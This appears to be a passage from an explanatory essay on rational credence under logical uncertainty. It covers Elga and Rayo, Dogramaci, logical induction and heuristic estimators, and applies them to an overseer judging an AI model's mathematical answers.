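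Elga and Rayo propose representing a person's credences with a table that pairs each condition the person might be in with its own set of credences. Their example is someone trying to complete a six-letter English word that ends in "MT". The person knows how to spell "dreamt" and would use the word correctly in an essay, but cannot think of it while staring at the blanks. Each set of credences in the table obeys the probability axioms, and the person should act on the set that goes with their present condition. They need to respect an obvious entailment only in conditions where they are attending to the relevant sentences.

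For Elga and Rayo, thinking then consists of moving attention around. In one of their examples, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson does not see this at first. He attends to its parts one at a time, learns how "and", "or" or "not" works in each, and updates all his sets of credences each time. His credence in the sentence eventually reaches 0, and he turns down the bet. Elga and Rayo treat each choice of what to think about next as an ordinary decision, which is rational if it maximises expected utility. They acknowledge that this threatens a regress, because deciding whether to deliberate also takes deliberation.

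Another of Elga and Rayo's examples resembles the overseer's situation. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. It is obviously reasonable for Watson to look. Standard theory implies that he is already certain of the answer, so looking is not worth even a tiny effort. It also implies that the overseer should not spend a cent asking the model for the digit of π. On their theory, asking makes sense because the overseer lacks access to the digit in the condition that matters.

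Their theory also suits an overseer that is a team, whose members may each hold part of the relevant evidence. Pettigrew argues that nobody can rule out every world in which a claim is false without realising they have done so. That is plausible for one person, but a team's files might together rule out nine of the ten possible digits without anyone having combined the results. A team might also have a record of the model's past errors that nobody thinks of when the model answers. On this theory, the team should show that record to whoever makes the decision.

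The theory has some drawbacks. No false mathematical claim is true in any possible world, so Elga and Rayo give credence to worlds where the sentence is true because its words mean something else. Bjerring and Tang reject this mix of fragments and ignorance about words. Elga and Rayo also admit that their simple model can be too demanding. They credit Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who gives 4/52 to the next card being an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. Their rule requires the player to give 16/52 to "ace or heart" immediately, though many people would excuse a player who had not yet done the sum.

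Skipper and Bjerring instead limit the number of steps. In their definition, A n-entails B if a person can derive B from A with at most n applications of some chosen inference rules. For example, if the only rule is to infer either part of an "and" sentence, then "(P and Q) and (P and Q)" 2-entails P but does not 1-entail it. This avoids the problem with chains, because two entailments of n steps each may take 2n steps together.

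Under their main theorem, if A n-entails B and a person's credence in A is x, then some reasoning of at most n steps would bring the person's credence in B to at least x. Before doing that reasoning, the person may have any credence in B. They also redefine conditional credence so that Bayes' theorem still holds when impossible worlds are included, which lets the overseer update on the model's answer as before.

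After the model answers, an overseer can ask how many steps it would still take to become certain, and can request answers that leave fewer. If the model supplies Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1, an overseer with paper can become certain by multiplying a 9-digit number by a 12-digit one, which takes 108 single-digit products and some addition. A bare claim about the 10^15th digit of π leaves the overseer with as many steps as before.

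Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that this describes what people can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring doubt that a formal theory should require particular inferences. They share Harman's worry about cluttering the mind, and nobody expects a formal theory to list which evidence people should collect either. Pettigrew partly fills this gap with his condition that one should reason whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and he regards the two projects as complementary.

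### Credences that come from reasoning

Dogramaci rejects the other approaches and holds that a credence is rational if and only if the reasoning that led to it followed correct rules. He compares this with ordinary belief in a theorem. The axioms of arithmetic entail that every natural number is the sum of four squares, but that alone does not justify anyone in believing it. A person has to reason their way to it in small steps or learn it from someone trustworthy.

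The rules are permissions, which can become obligations when a person is or should be interested in the question. Those he proposes include these:

- Someone who knows a claim, or has grasped a proof of it, may give it a credence of 1.
- Someone who knows that two claims exclude each other may give "one or the other" the sum of their credences.
- Someone with credence x in p, and credence y in q given p, may give "p and q" a credence of xy.

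Dogramaci sets the starting credence by direct inference, which moves from how common something is in a group to a credence about one member. If about one in ten digits of π is a 7 and the overseer knows nothing else relevant about a particular digit, the overseer may give credence 0.1 to its being 7. The rules about products and sums then supply the figures that Bayes' rule needs, and the credence in 7 rises to 0.9 when the model outputs 7. If the overseer later computes the digit, the result overrides this credence.

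On Dogramaci's account, a credence of 0.9 based on a whim is faulty because no plausible rule leads from a whim to 0.9. The account also distinguishes between two overseers who both give 0.9 to 7 after hearing the model, if one relied on the model's record and the other just hoped it was right. This suggests that a group should record the reasons for its credences as well as the numbers. Dogramaci holds that a person who forgets that a belief came from Smith, and later learns that Smith is a liar, can rationally keep the belief. A group can avoid this kind of forgetting by logging which model supported which claim.

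But Dogramaci's account is incomplete where the overseer needs it most. He considers only rules that cannot lead from truth to falsehood, so he leaves direct inference, the rule that supplies the 0.1, to others. His rules can also conflict. An overseer with credence 0.6 in both "odd" and "even" may revise them to add up to 1, but the rules do not determine whether to move to 0.5 and 0.5 or to 0.6 and 0.4. Dogramaci says he does not know how to settle such conflicts in general.

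### The whim that passes

All these proposals except Dogramaci's allow an overseer to favor one digit on a whim. If the overseer gives 0.9 to 7 and 1/90 to each other digit, the ten credences add up to 1. Hacking's, Pettigrew's and Gaifman's rules permit this, and so do Garber's if the overseer gives the same credences to the ten entailment sentences. Elga and Rayo's rules permit it in any condition where the overseer has not done the computation, and Skipper and Bjerring's permit it if the overseer cannot do the computation. By Seidenfeld et al.'s measure, these credences have no fault that the overseer could detect.

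The difference between the two overseers affects what they should do. Suppose again that naming the right digit wins a dollar. For the overseer with 0.1 on each digit, a guess is worth 10 cents and the model's answer is worth 90, so it makes sense to pay up to 80 cents to ask the model. The overseer with 0.9 on 7 thinks that guessing 7 is already worth 90 cents. If the model outputs 4, this overseer's credences in 4 and in 7 come out equal:

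- The digit is 4 and the model outputs 4: 1/90 × 0.9 = 0.01
- The digit is 7 and the model outputs 4: 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.01

The same happens with every other digit except 7, so no answer could give this overseer a reason to expect a different guess to do better. They therefore expect no benefit from asking the model. Pettigrew's advice to reason whenever the benefit justifies the effort does not help here, because the overseer estimates the benefit using the credences that are in question.

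Dogramaci raised a more extreme form of the objection: personal versions of the axioms require nothing, because for all someone knows, any claim could be false. Pettigrew answers that each person has ruled some things out. He has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so the rules require him to be certain of it, though they don't require this of a beginner. This shows that the rules require something, but it does not help with the digit, because the overseer has not ruled out any value for it.

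One could also reply that coherence was never meant to single out one credence. Standard probability theory lets people start with very different credences about the weather, and subjectivists such as de Finetti accept this. Shared evidence can then bring those credences together. If a second model also outputs 4, the overseer who began with 0.9 on 7 moves to 0.987 on 4, and the one who began with 0.1 on each digit moves to 0.999. But this works only if the two models' errors are independent, and models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. Until independent evidence arrives, the overseer has to act on their initial credence.

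A better reply is that an overseer who follows the whim ignores evidence they already have. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* tests the hypothesis that each digit occurs equally often in π and in several other constants, and finds overwhelming evidence for it. Together with direct inference, this supports 0.1 and counts against 0.9. That seems right for the digit, but the support comes from a frequency and a rule for applying it, not from coherence. For a 200-page proof, there is no obvious frequency to use. The overseer could compare it with all long proofs, all proofs by this model, or all proposed solutions to famous conjectures, and each comparison might suggest a different credence.

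For now, the overseer can use the weakened axioms to catch inconsistencies and to update on the model's answers, but must get the initial credence from some other source. Logical induction, the subject of Yuan's post, imposes a stronger constraint by treating credences as market prices that traders looking for patterns must not be able to exploit.

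## Logical induction: credences as prices that no trader can exploit

An overseer who on a whim assigns credence 0.9 to a single digit being 7 breaks no coherence rule. But if the overseer did this for digit after digit, they would be right only about a tenth of the time, and anyone who noticed could make money by betting against them. Logical induction therefore requires credences to leave no pattern of error from which a bettor with limited computing power could profit forever. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues stated this requirement precisely in *Logical Induction* (2016) and proved that an algorithm can meet it.

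### What coherent distributions could not deliver

Earlier work assigned a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability and every theorem has probability 1.

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent distribution is a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to give every sentence a truth value. It can therefore express uncertainty about sentences that the axioms leave open, but not about a digit of π, which they settle. No algorithm can compute such a distribution, which *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes as the state a reasoner might reach after thinking forever.

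Abram Demski showed in 2012 that an algorithm can approach a coherent assignment of probabilities in the limit. But coherence in the limit doesn't constrain the probabilities on any particular day. The algorithm could give arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a computation until it had run the computation, then switch to 0 or 1. An overseer needs a sensible credence before the computation has been run.

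*Inductive Coherence* added conditions that take effect earlier. The main one applies when a program can quickly list groups of three sentences, with exactly one provably true sentence in each group. For large n, the probabilities in the nth group must add up to nearly 1 by the nth round of calculation, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then. It follows that the probabilities of the ten possible values of a distant digit of π will also add up to nearly 1. However, the paper concedes that there is no reason to expect each value to get about 1/10. Arbitrary probabilities that satisfied the philosophers' rules could satisfy these conditions too.

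### The pieces of the definition

Logical induction starts with a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing the process as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

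A market, which is a computable sequence of daily price lists, runs alongside this process. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, like the betting tickets described earlier. The share's price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence, and anyone may buy or sell at that price.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. Its running time on day n must stay below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. The trader gets more time every day, but usually not enough to settle the sentences it bets on. The strategy determines how many shares to buy or sell, given that day's prices and all earlier ones. It must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in the order.

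Traders don't need to know whether a sentence is true, or even what it is about. For example, a simple trader can compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

To define exploitation, we have to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which shares will pay. A world is plausible on day n if it gives every sentence a truth value, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes true every sentence the process has listed so far. Like Pettigrew's worlds, plausible worlds may be logically impossible in ways nobody has discovered yet. The trader's cash and shares have a definite value in each plausible world. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

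For example, suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. The process then outputs the statement that at least one of the two sentences is true. The shares are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even if the process never settles either sentence. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could exploit it by repeating the purchase.

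The logical induction criterion is that no trader with polynomial running time exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

The logical induction criterion weakens the Dutch book argument in two ways. Under the old argument, any sure loss counted as irrational, however small, and the bookmaker was allowed to know the digit of π. Under the new criterion, credences fail only if a bookmaker can compute its bets efficiently and win without limit while risking a limited amount. An overseer who once pays 9 cents for a losing ticket on 7 does not violate this criterion.

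### A trader that bets on a run of true statements

Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove that it does so for all inputs. Let the nth statement be "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". Each statement is a theorem, because running the program on that input proves it. Suppose the proof of the nth statement arrives on day 10n, and the market prices every statement at 50 cents until its proof arrives.

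A patient trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar, and only then buy a share in the current day's statement:

| Day of purchase | Statement | Day the proof arrives | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 10 | $0.50 |
| 10 | 10th | 100 | $1.00 |
| 100 | 100th | 1,000 | $1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000th | 10,000 | $2.00 |

The trader is never more than 50 cents down in any plausible world, and its profit grows without limit. It therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep pricing these statements at 50 cents.

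A price of 95 cents is still exploitable, because the trader earns 5 cents a round. If the nth statement cost less than 95 cents on day n for infinitely many n, a trader that bought only on those days would exploit the market. So the price can be below 95 cents on only finitely many of these days, and the same is true for 99 cents or any other threshold below a dollar. The price of the nth statement on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even though its proof won't arrive until day 10n. This would also be true if the proof took 2^n days.

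In this example, a trader that bought a share every day would have spent $500 by day 1,000, when only the first 100 statements had proofs. In the worst plausible world it would be down $400, and this loss would keep growing without limit. The trader therefore does not count as exploiting the market, even though every share it buys will eventually pay. The actual proof in *Logical Induction* uses a patient trader that never has more than one unproven share outstanding. To keep its strategy continuous, it buys a fraction of a share when the price is only slightly too low.

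The example also shows how weakly the criterion can constrain prices. A market that priced these statements at 50 cents for a million days would have lost only $3 to the patient trader.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm has to choose each day's prices knowing that the traders will react to them. It could not always avoid exploitation if a strategy could jump from buying to selling at a particular price. For example, a trader could buy one share of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sell one. At any price below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader has bought a share that pays a dollar for less than 50 cents. At 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and the trader has sold a worthless share for at least 50 cents. A continuous trader has to reduce its purchases gradually to zero before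 it starts selling, so at some price it neither buys nor sells.

To find such prices for a single trader, we define an adjustment to the price list. It raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and limits the result to between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves some price list unchanged. For instance, if a trader buys 0.8 − x shares when the price is x dollars, the adjustment leaves a price of 80 cents unchanged, because the trader buys nothing at that price. At a fixed point, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches for an approximate fixed point at which the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, so its gains over all days add up to less than $1.

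The remaining step is to combine all the traders into one, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a trading firm:

1. List every polynomial-time trader by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit. The kth trader joins the firm on day k, so the firm is finite on any given day.
2. For every whole number b, make a copy of each trader that shrinks its orders whenever it might otherwise lose more than b dollars in a plausible world.
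3. Give the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b). With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.

If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. That copy's gains would grow without limit while the other copies lost at most $2, so the firm's gains would also grow without limit. But the algorithm sets prices so that the firm gains less than $1 in total. Since the firm includes every polynomial-time trader, no such trader can exploit the market.

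### Theorems that follow from the criterion

Many of the properties that philosophers had asked for separately follow from this one criterion. Each proof shows that if the market lacked the property, some trader could exploit it.

The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, earning 20 cents each time. The limiting prices form a coherent distribution, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0, so a logical inductor shares the limit property of Demski's algorithm.

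The patient trader illustrates a theorem about learning to trust statements before they are proved. If a polynomial-time program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas, often without proofs, that Hardy tried to verify. After verifying enough of these formulas, Hardy could reasonably trust later ones he could not prove. An overseer whose model had never been wrong would be in the same position.

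Prices also reflect logical relationships between claims early. A trader would buy contracts on all ten possible values of a digit if they cost less than a dollar in total, and sell all ten if they cost more. The ten prices must therefore approach a total of one dollar before anyone computes the digit, as they did under *Inductive Coherence*.

Each of the ten prices must also approach 1/10 if the digits are hard to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of statements pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true statements tends to p, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite part that a polynomial-time rule could pick out using the market's prices. For such a sequence, they prove that the price of the nth statement on day n approaches p. If the price of "the digit is 7" were instead 90 cents at one distant position after another, a trader could sell a share each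 time and pay out a dollar about once in ten sales, for an average gain of 80 cents a share.

This rules out setting credences on a whim as a policy, assuming that no efficiently computable rule predicts distant digits of π. Nobody has proved that assumption, but if such a rule existed, some trader would use it and the prices would have to reflect it.

The same theorem applies to a model's answers. Suppose that 90% of the statements "the model's nth answer is correct" are true, and that no efficiently computable rule separates the right answers from the wrong ones. If the deductive process eventually settles each statement, the price of the nth statement on day n must approach 0.9 as n grows. If the errors are concentrated in, say, the longest answers, a trader can profit from that pattern, so the prices for long and short answers must move apart.

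### Calibration when claims stand or fall together

Logical inductors are also calibrated, with a qualification. Across the days on which the market prices that day's statement at about 80 cents, the proportion of true statements converges to about 80% if it converges at all. If it never converges, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often, but may be far from it in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a reasoner looks badly calibrated despite having done nothing wrong. Statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the statements in a cluster are true if one very distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each statement a credence of 0.5. But if the cluster of a billion turns out true, at least 90% of all the statements so far are true. A model's claims can form clusters too. If a hundred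 of them rest on the same lemma, they provide little more evidence about the overseer's calibration than one claim would.

Calibration is also easy to fake. If too few of a forecaster's 80% claims come true, it can add claims that are sure to be true and price those at 80% as well. A stronger theorem rules this out. In any subsequence that a polynomial-time rule can pick out using the prices, the average price must match the proportion of true statements, as long as that proportion converges. If it doesn't, the match still holds when the reasoner can learn whether the earlier statements in the subsequence were true before pricing the next.

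### Trust in one's own later prices

A logical inductor is a program, so some of the sentences it prices are about its own future prices. Its price for a statement today approaches its expected value for the statement's price on a given later day. If that expected value were higher than today's price, a trader could buy now and sell later.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a reasoner can expect no change in its credence on average and still not trust its later credence. Suppose it gives a claim 0.5 and expects to work out the answer later, but then to move to 0 if the claim is true and to 1 if it is false. Its expected later credence is still 0.5, yet it plainly should not rely on that later credence.

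The theorem on self-trust excludes such cases. Roughly, it states that

pr_now(claim given that pr_later(claim) > p) is at least about p.

A reasoner whose credence in a claim is 0.3 today, and who learns that it will be above 0.95 next year, should raise it to at least about 0.95 now. This rule fails for sentences such as "my credence in this sentence next year will be below 0.95", because learning that next year's credence will be 0.95 or more shows that the sentence is false. The theorem avoids the problem by using only approximate information about the later price.

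This gives a precise account of deferring to one's own later self, who has had longer to think. It doesn't directly apply to an overseer deferring to a model, because the model is not the overseer's later self. Trust between different logical inductors is a separate question, which Demski took up in 2026.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these theorems concern what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. If you set every price on day 23 to zero, a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from one bad day. The same is true of any finite number of bad days. So any list of credences an overseer could write down, however foolish, could be the beginning of a logical inductor's prices.

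A natural response is to ask how long one has to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can give a general answer. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin, and compute a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. One could then test whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once:

- Look for a proof of the sentence.
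- Look for a margin and a day after the computed deadline on which the price is still outside that margin.

The first search succeeds if the sentence is a theorem, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because the price of a sentence without a proof settles below $1. But no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem. So an overseer who sees a logical inductor price a claim at 97 cents has no general way to tell whether it has already learned the relevant pattern.

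The algorithm is also extremely slow. To test one candidate price list, it may have to go through every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded, which for 30 sentences means more than a billion combinations. It repeats this for each candidate until it finds one that works. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their theory to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but whose idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones is now common in machine learning. They suggest that a market with a few fast traders in a narrow field might work well, but do not test this.

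Logical induction is also limited in how confident it can become in general statements, such as Gödel's example about runs of zeros in π. If the statement is true, each case is a theorem, so for large n a logical inductor becomes confident in the nth case by day n. But if the axioms do not prove the general statement, its price settles below $1, however many cases the process confirms. No computable method can be coherent in the limit and also make the probability of every true statement of this kind approach 1, as Gödel wanted.

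Finally, nobody can direct the algorithm to concentrate on one conjecture. In the comments under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield objected that this leaves out one of the most interesting things about mathematical belief, which is how a mathematician arrives at a reasoned credence in a particular conjecture. His example was someone who has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, the credence should rise to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.

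Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied in the same discussion that a logical inductor will in time exploit any analogy that leads to explicit predictions. If mathematicians' hunches come from a procedure that a polynomial-time program could carry out, a trader can use it, and the prices must become at least as accurate as the hunches. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, doubted that many real analogies can be written as matching lists of statements. Benson-Tilsen's reply also concerns long sequences of hunches, while Corfield's example is about a single formula. Heuristic estimators, which revise an estimate of one quantity as new arguments come in, are closer to what Corfield wanted.

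### A standard for errors, without a number for today

An overseer can still use the criterion to test its own credences. It can record its credences and which claims were correct, then look for an easily computed betting rule that would have made money against them. Suppose the overseer gave credence 0.9 to each of 200 answers and 180 were correct, which is perfect calibration overall. But only 35 of the 50 longest answers were correct, compared with 145 of the other 150. A trader who sold a share in each long answer at 90 cents would have collected $45 and paid out $35. The overseer should lower its credence in long answers to about 0.7 and raise the rest to about 0.97.

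The overseer can choose how hard to look for rules that would profit by betting against its credences. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework works with slower or faster traders, and that weaker traders produce a less capable market that takes less computation to run. An overseer might test only rules based on length, subject and the model's stated confidence. If it tries a hundred rules on 200 claims, some will show a profit by luck, so it should check that a rule keeps winning on new claims before acting on it.

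The test works only on claims that somebody eventually checks. In the theory, the deductive process reaches every theorem, so a trader who buys shares in one is eventually paid. But an overseer may never check most of what a model produces. If it never checks long proofs, no bet on a long proof pays out, and its credences in them can stay wrong indefinitely without anyone noticing.

The criterion also does not determine what credence to give the next claim. The overseer can still compare the 200-page proof with several different groups of proofs. A logical inductor does not have to choose among these groups, because in the long run its prices must leave no exploitable error in any of them. But the overseer has to set a credence for this proof now, and the criterion permits both 0.6 and 0.95. Choosing between those values requires evidence or arguments about the proof itself.

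## Heuristic arguments: estimates that stand until a better argument arrives

Mathematicians can often estimate a quantity with some confidence long before anyone can prove much about it. A heuristic argument supports such an estimate by reasoning about the structure of the problem, and a further argument can overturn it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, trace much of this reasoning to one default. To estimate the expected value of a product XY when nothing is known about how X and Y are related, multiply their separate expected values:

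E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

The default estimate of the probability that two events X and Y both happen is the product of their probabilities. If someone points out a relation between X and Y, the estimate has to change. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a group that tries to explain the behavior of neural networks, call this the presumption of independence. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating essentially the same rule in 2012.

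### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. According to 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, the OpenAI researcher Weijie Su used AI in the summer of 2026 to show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, and considers a proof for a gap of 2 still far away. Estimating the number of twin primes below a million takes only a few lines:

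1. As before, the chance that x is prime is about 1/ln x, and the chance for x + 2 is almost the same.
2. Nothing so far connects the two events, so the probability that both numbers are prime is about 1/(ln x)².
3. Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

But the two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The prime 3 divides neither number only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which happens 1/3 of the time. If divisibility by 3 were independent for the two numbers, this would happen 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of the time, so the estimate has to shrink by a quarter. Each larger prime also shrinks the estimate, but by less.

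| Prime | Divides neither number, if independent | Divides neither number, in fact | Correction | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 | 1.37 |
| All primes | | | | 1.32 |

Multiplying 6,250 by 1.32 gives about 8,250 pairs. The true number is 8,169, so the corrected estimate is about 1% too high, while the uncorrected one was 24% too low.

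Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. The uncorrected argument gives about one twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. The more serious risk is that everyone has missed a relation. Someone who applied the same three steps to x and x + 1 without noticing that one of them must be even would expect about 6,250 pairs of neighboring primes below a million, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3. A probability from a heuristic argument accounts for chance but not for missed relations, so an overseer has to allow for those separately.

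The right size for the allowance is hard to know. No positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, though the presumption of independence makes it almost certain that some do. The argument fails because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, so the solutions are far from independent. By contrast, the heuristic argument predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988.

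An overseer can use the method to improve the earlier estimate that 2^67 − 1 has about a 1 in 46 chance of being prime, which is the rate for numbers of that size. Every prime factor of 2^67 − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134, so none is smaller than 134. Only about 11% of numbers have no prime factor below 134, so the estimate rises about ninefold, to 0.19. The same adjustment gives about 0.15 for 2^89 − 1. These are sensible credences before any test, but they can't replace one, since 2^67 − 1 is composite and 2^89 − 1, which got the lower estimate, is prime.

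### A program that weighs arguments

A proof checker accepts a valid proof, but without one it gives no verdict on the claim. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program, called a heuristic estimator, that always outputs a best guess. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and does not look for arguments of its own. It needs a set because no single heuristic argument is conclusive. If Alice gives a reason to believe a claim and Bob gives a reason to doubt it, the estimator has to combine them.

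They ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Given a suitable version of a proof that X is not negative, the estimate of X is not negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

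They knew of no estimator with all six. One obvious candidate takes the best proven bounds on a quantity and returns the midpoint. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint estimate is 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), for a total of 2. But exactly one of these equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the products must add up to 1. The presumption of independence gives each 1/4.

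Another candidate treats every gate in a logic circuit as independent. In an example with three input bits, this gives a probability of 30/64, or 47%, that the circuit outputs 1 on a random input. The true probability is 25%, and the estimate is off because two of the gates share an input.

The open problem is to build an estimator that accepts good arguments and rejects spurious ones. Mathematicians would be astonished if anything substantially changed the heuristic estimate of how common twin primes are. So there should be a way to formalize the argument for that estimate that keeps the estimator close to the accepted answer, even if someone adds many misleading arguments.

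Existing methods fall short of this. Harald Cramér's 1936 model treats the primes as a random set that contains each x with probability 1/ln x. To get the correction of 1.32, one has to add facts such as "primes above 2 are odd". But if one may add any provable fact about the primes and treat everything else as random, one can reach any conclusion. Number theorists avoid this by judging which facts to add, and nobody has turned that judgment into a rule.

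If someone did, the estimator could be applied to many open conjectures. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guessed they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments. A logical inductor would also come to rely on arguments of this kind after enough of them had succeeded, but it would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when first given the heuristic argument for it.

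For the 200-page proof, a heuristic argument could support a credence in the conjecture, but it would provide little evidence about whether the step on page 140 is valid.

### Errors that nobody could have predicted

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots √101 to √120. Without any arguments, the estimator should count each digit as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, which gives 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits are proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

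Before seeing the proof for √101, the estimator should expect its estimate after the proof to be 90 as well. If it expected 95, it should already have moved to 95. They call this iterated estimation, and write it as

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where G is the estimator, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of that set. A companion property, error orthogonality, requires the remaining error to be uncorrelated, in the estimator's own judgment, with any estimate made from the same arguments or some of them. If high estimates tended to be too high, for example, lowering them a little would make them better.

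An estimator could satisfy the first property by treating questions about its own output as a special case, without becoming any better at mathematics. The 2024 paper therefore also considers accuracy, which requires errors to average zero over a known distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. When the task is to estimate the average product of several related normal variables, computing an accurate estimator with a simple linear form is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

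Vanessa Kosoy's optimal polynomial-time estimators, introduced in 2016, instead define the right probability relative to a computing budget. Given a distribution of yes-or-no questions, a polynomial-time algorithm is an optimal estimator if no other polynomial-time algorithm has a noticeably lower average Brier score on those questions. For a randomly chosen distant digit of π, the optimal credence in 7 is again 0.1, as long as no such algorithm can predict the digits. With enough computing power to find the digit, the optimal credence would be 0 or 1.

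The errors of an optimal estimator are nearly uncorrelated with any other quantity that can be computed within the compute budget. Let e be the estimator's error, S such a quantity, and c the average of e × S. Subtracting the right multiple of S from every estimate lowers the average Brier score by c² divided by the average of S². So if c were noticeably different from zero, the estimator would not be optimal.

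Unlike the six properties, Kosoy's definition specifies exactly what it means for a credence to be the best an overseer could reach with limited computation. But someone still has to choose a distribution of questions for the 200-page proof, and the definition, like the logical induction criterion, does not determine the credence for a single claim. A good heuristic estimator, if anyone could build one, would give a credence for a single claim based on the arguments at hand.

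### Coincidences that need a reason

Suppose a model claims that 11% of the digits of π are 3s. Nobody has proved otherwise, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers argues that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is always a reason for it. We know of no reason for π to favor 3, so the claim is probably false. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this informal idea into a conjecture about circuits.

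The circuits map 3n bits to 3n bits and are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random circuit should therefore produce about 1,024 such cases, and the heuristic probability of none is about e^−1024, or 1 in 10^445.

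Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason, and that a fast program can check it. If the conjecture is true, then for every circuit with the property, some short string of advice makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits no string does.

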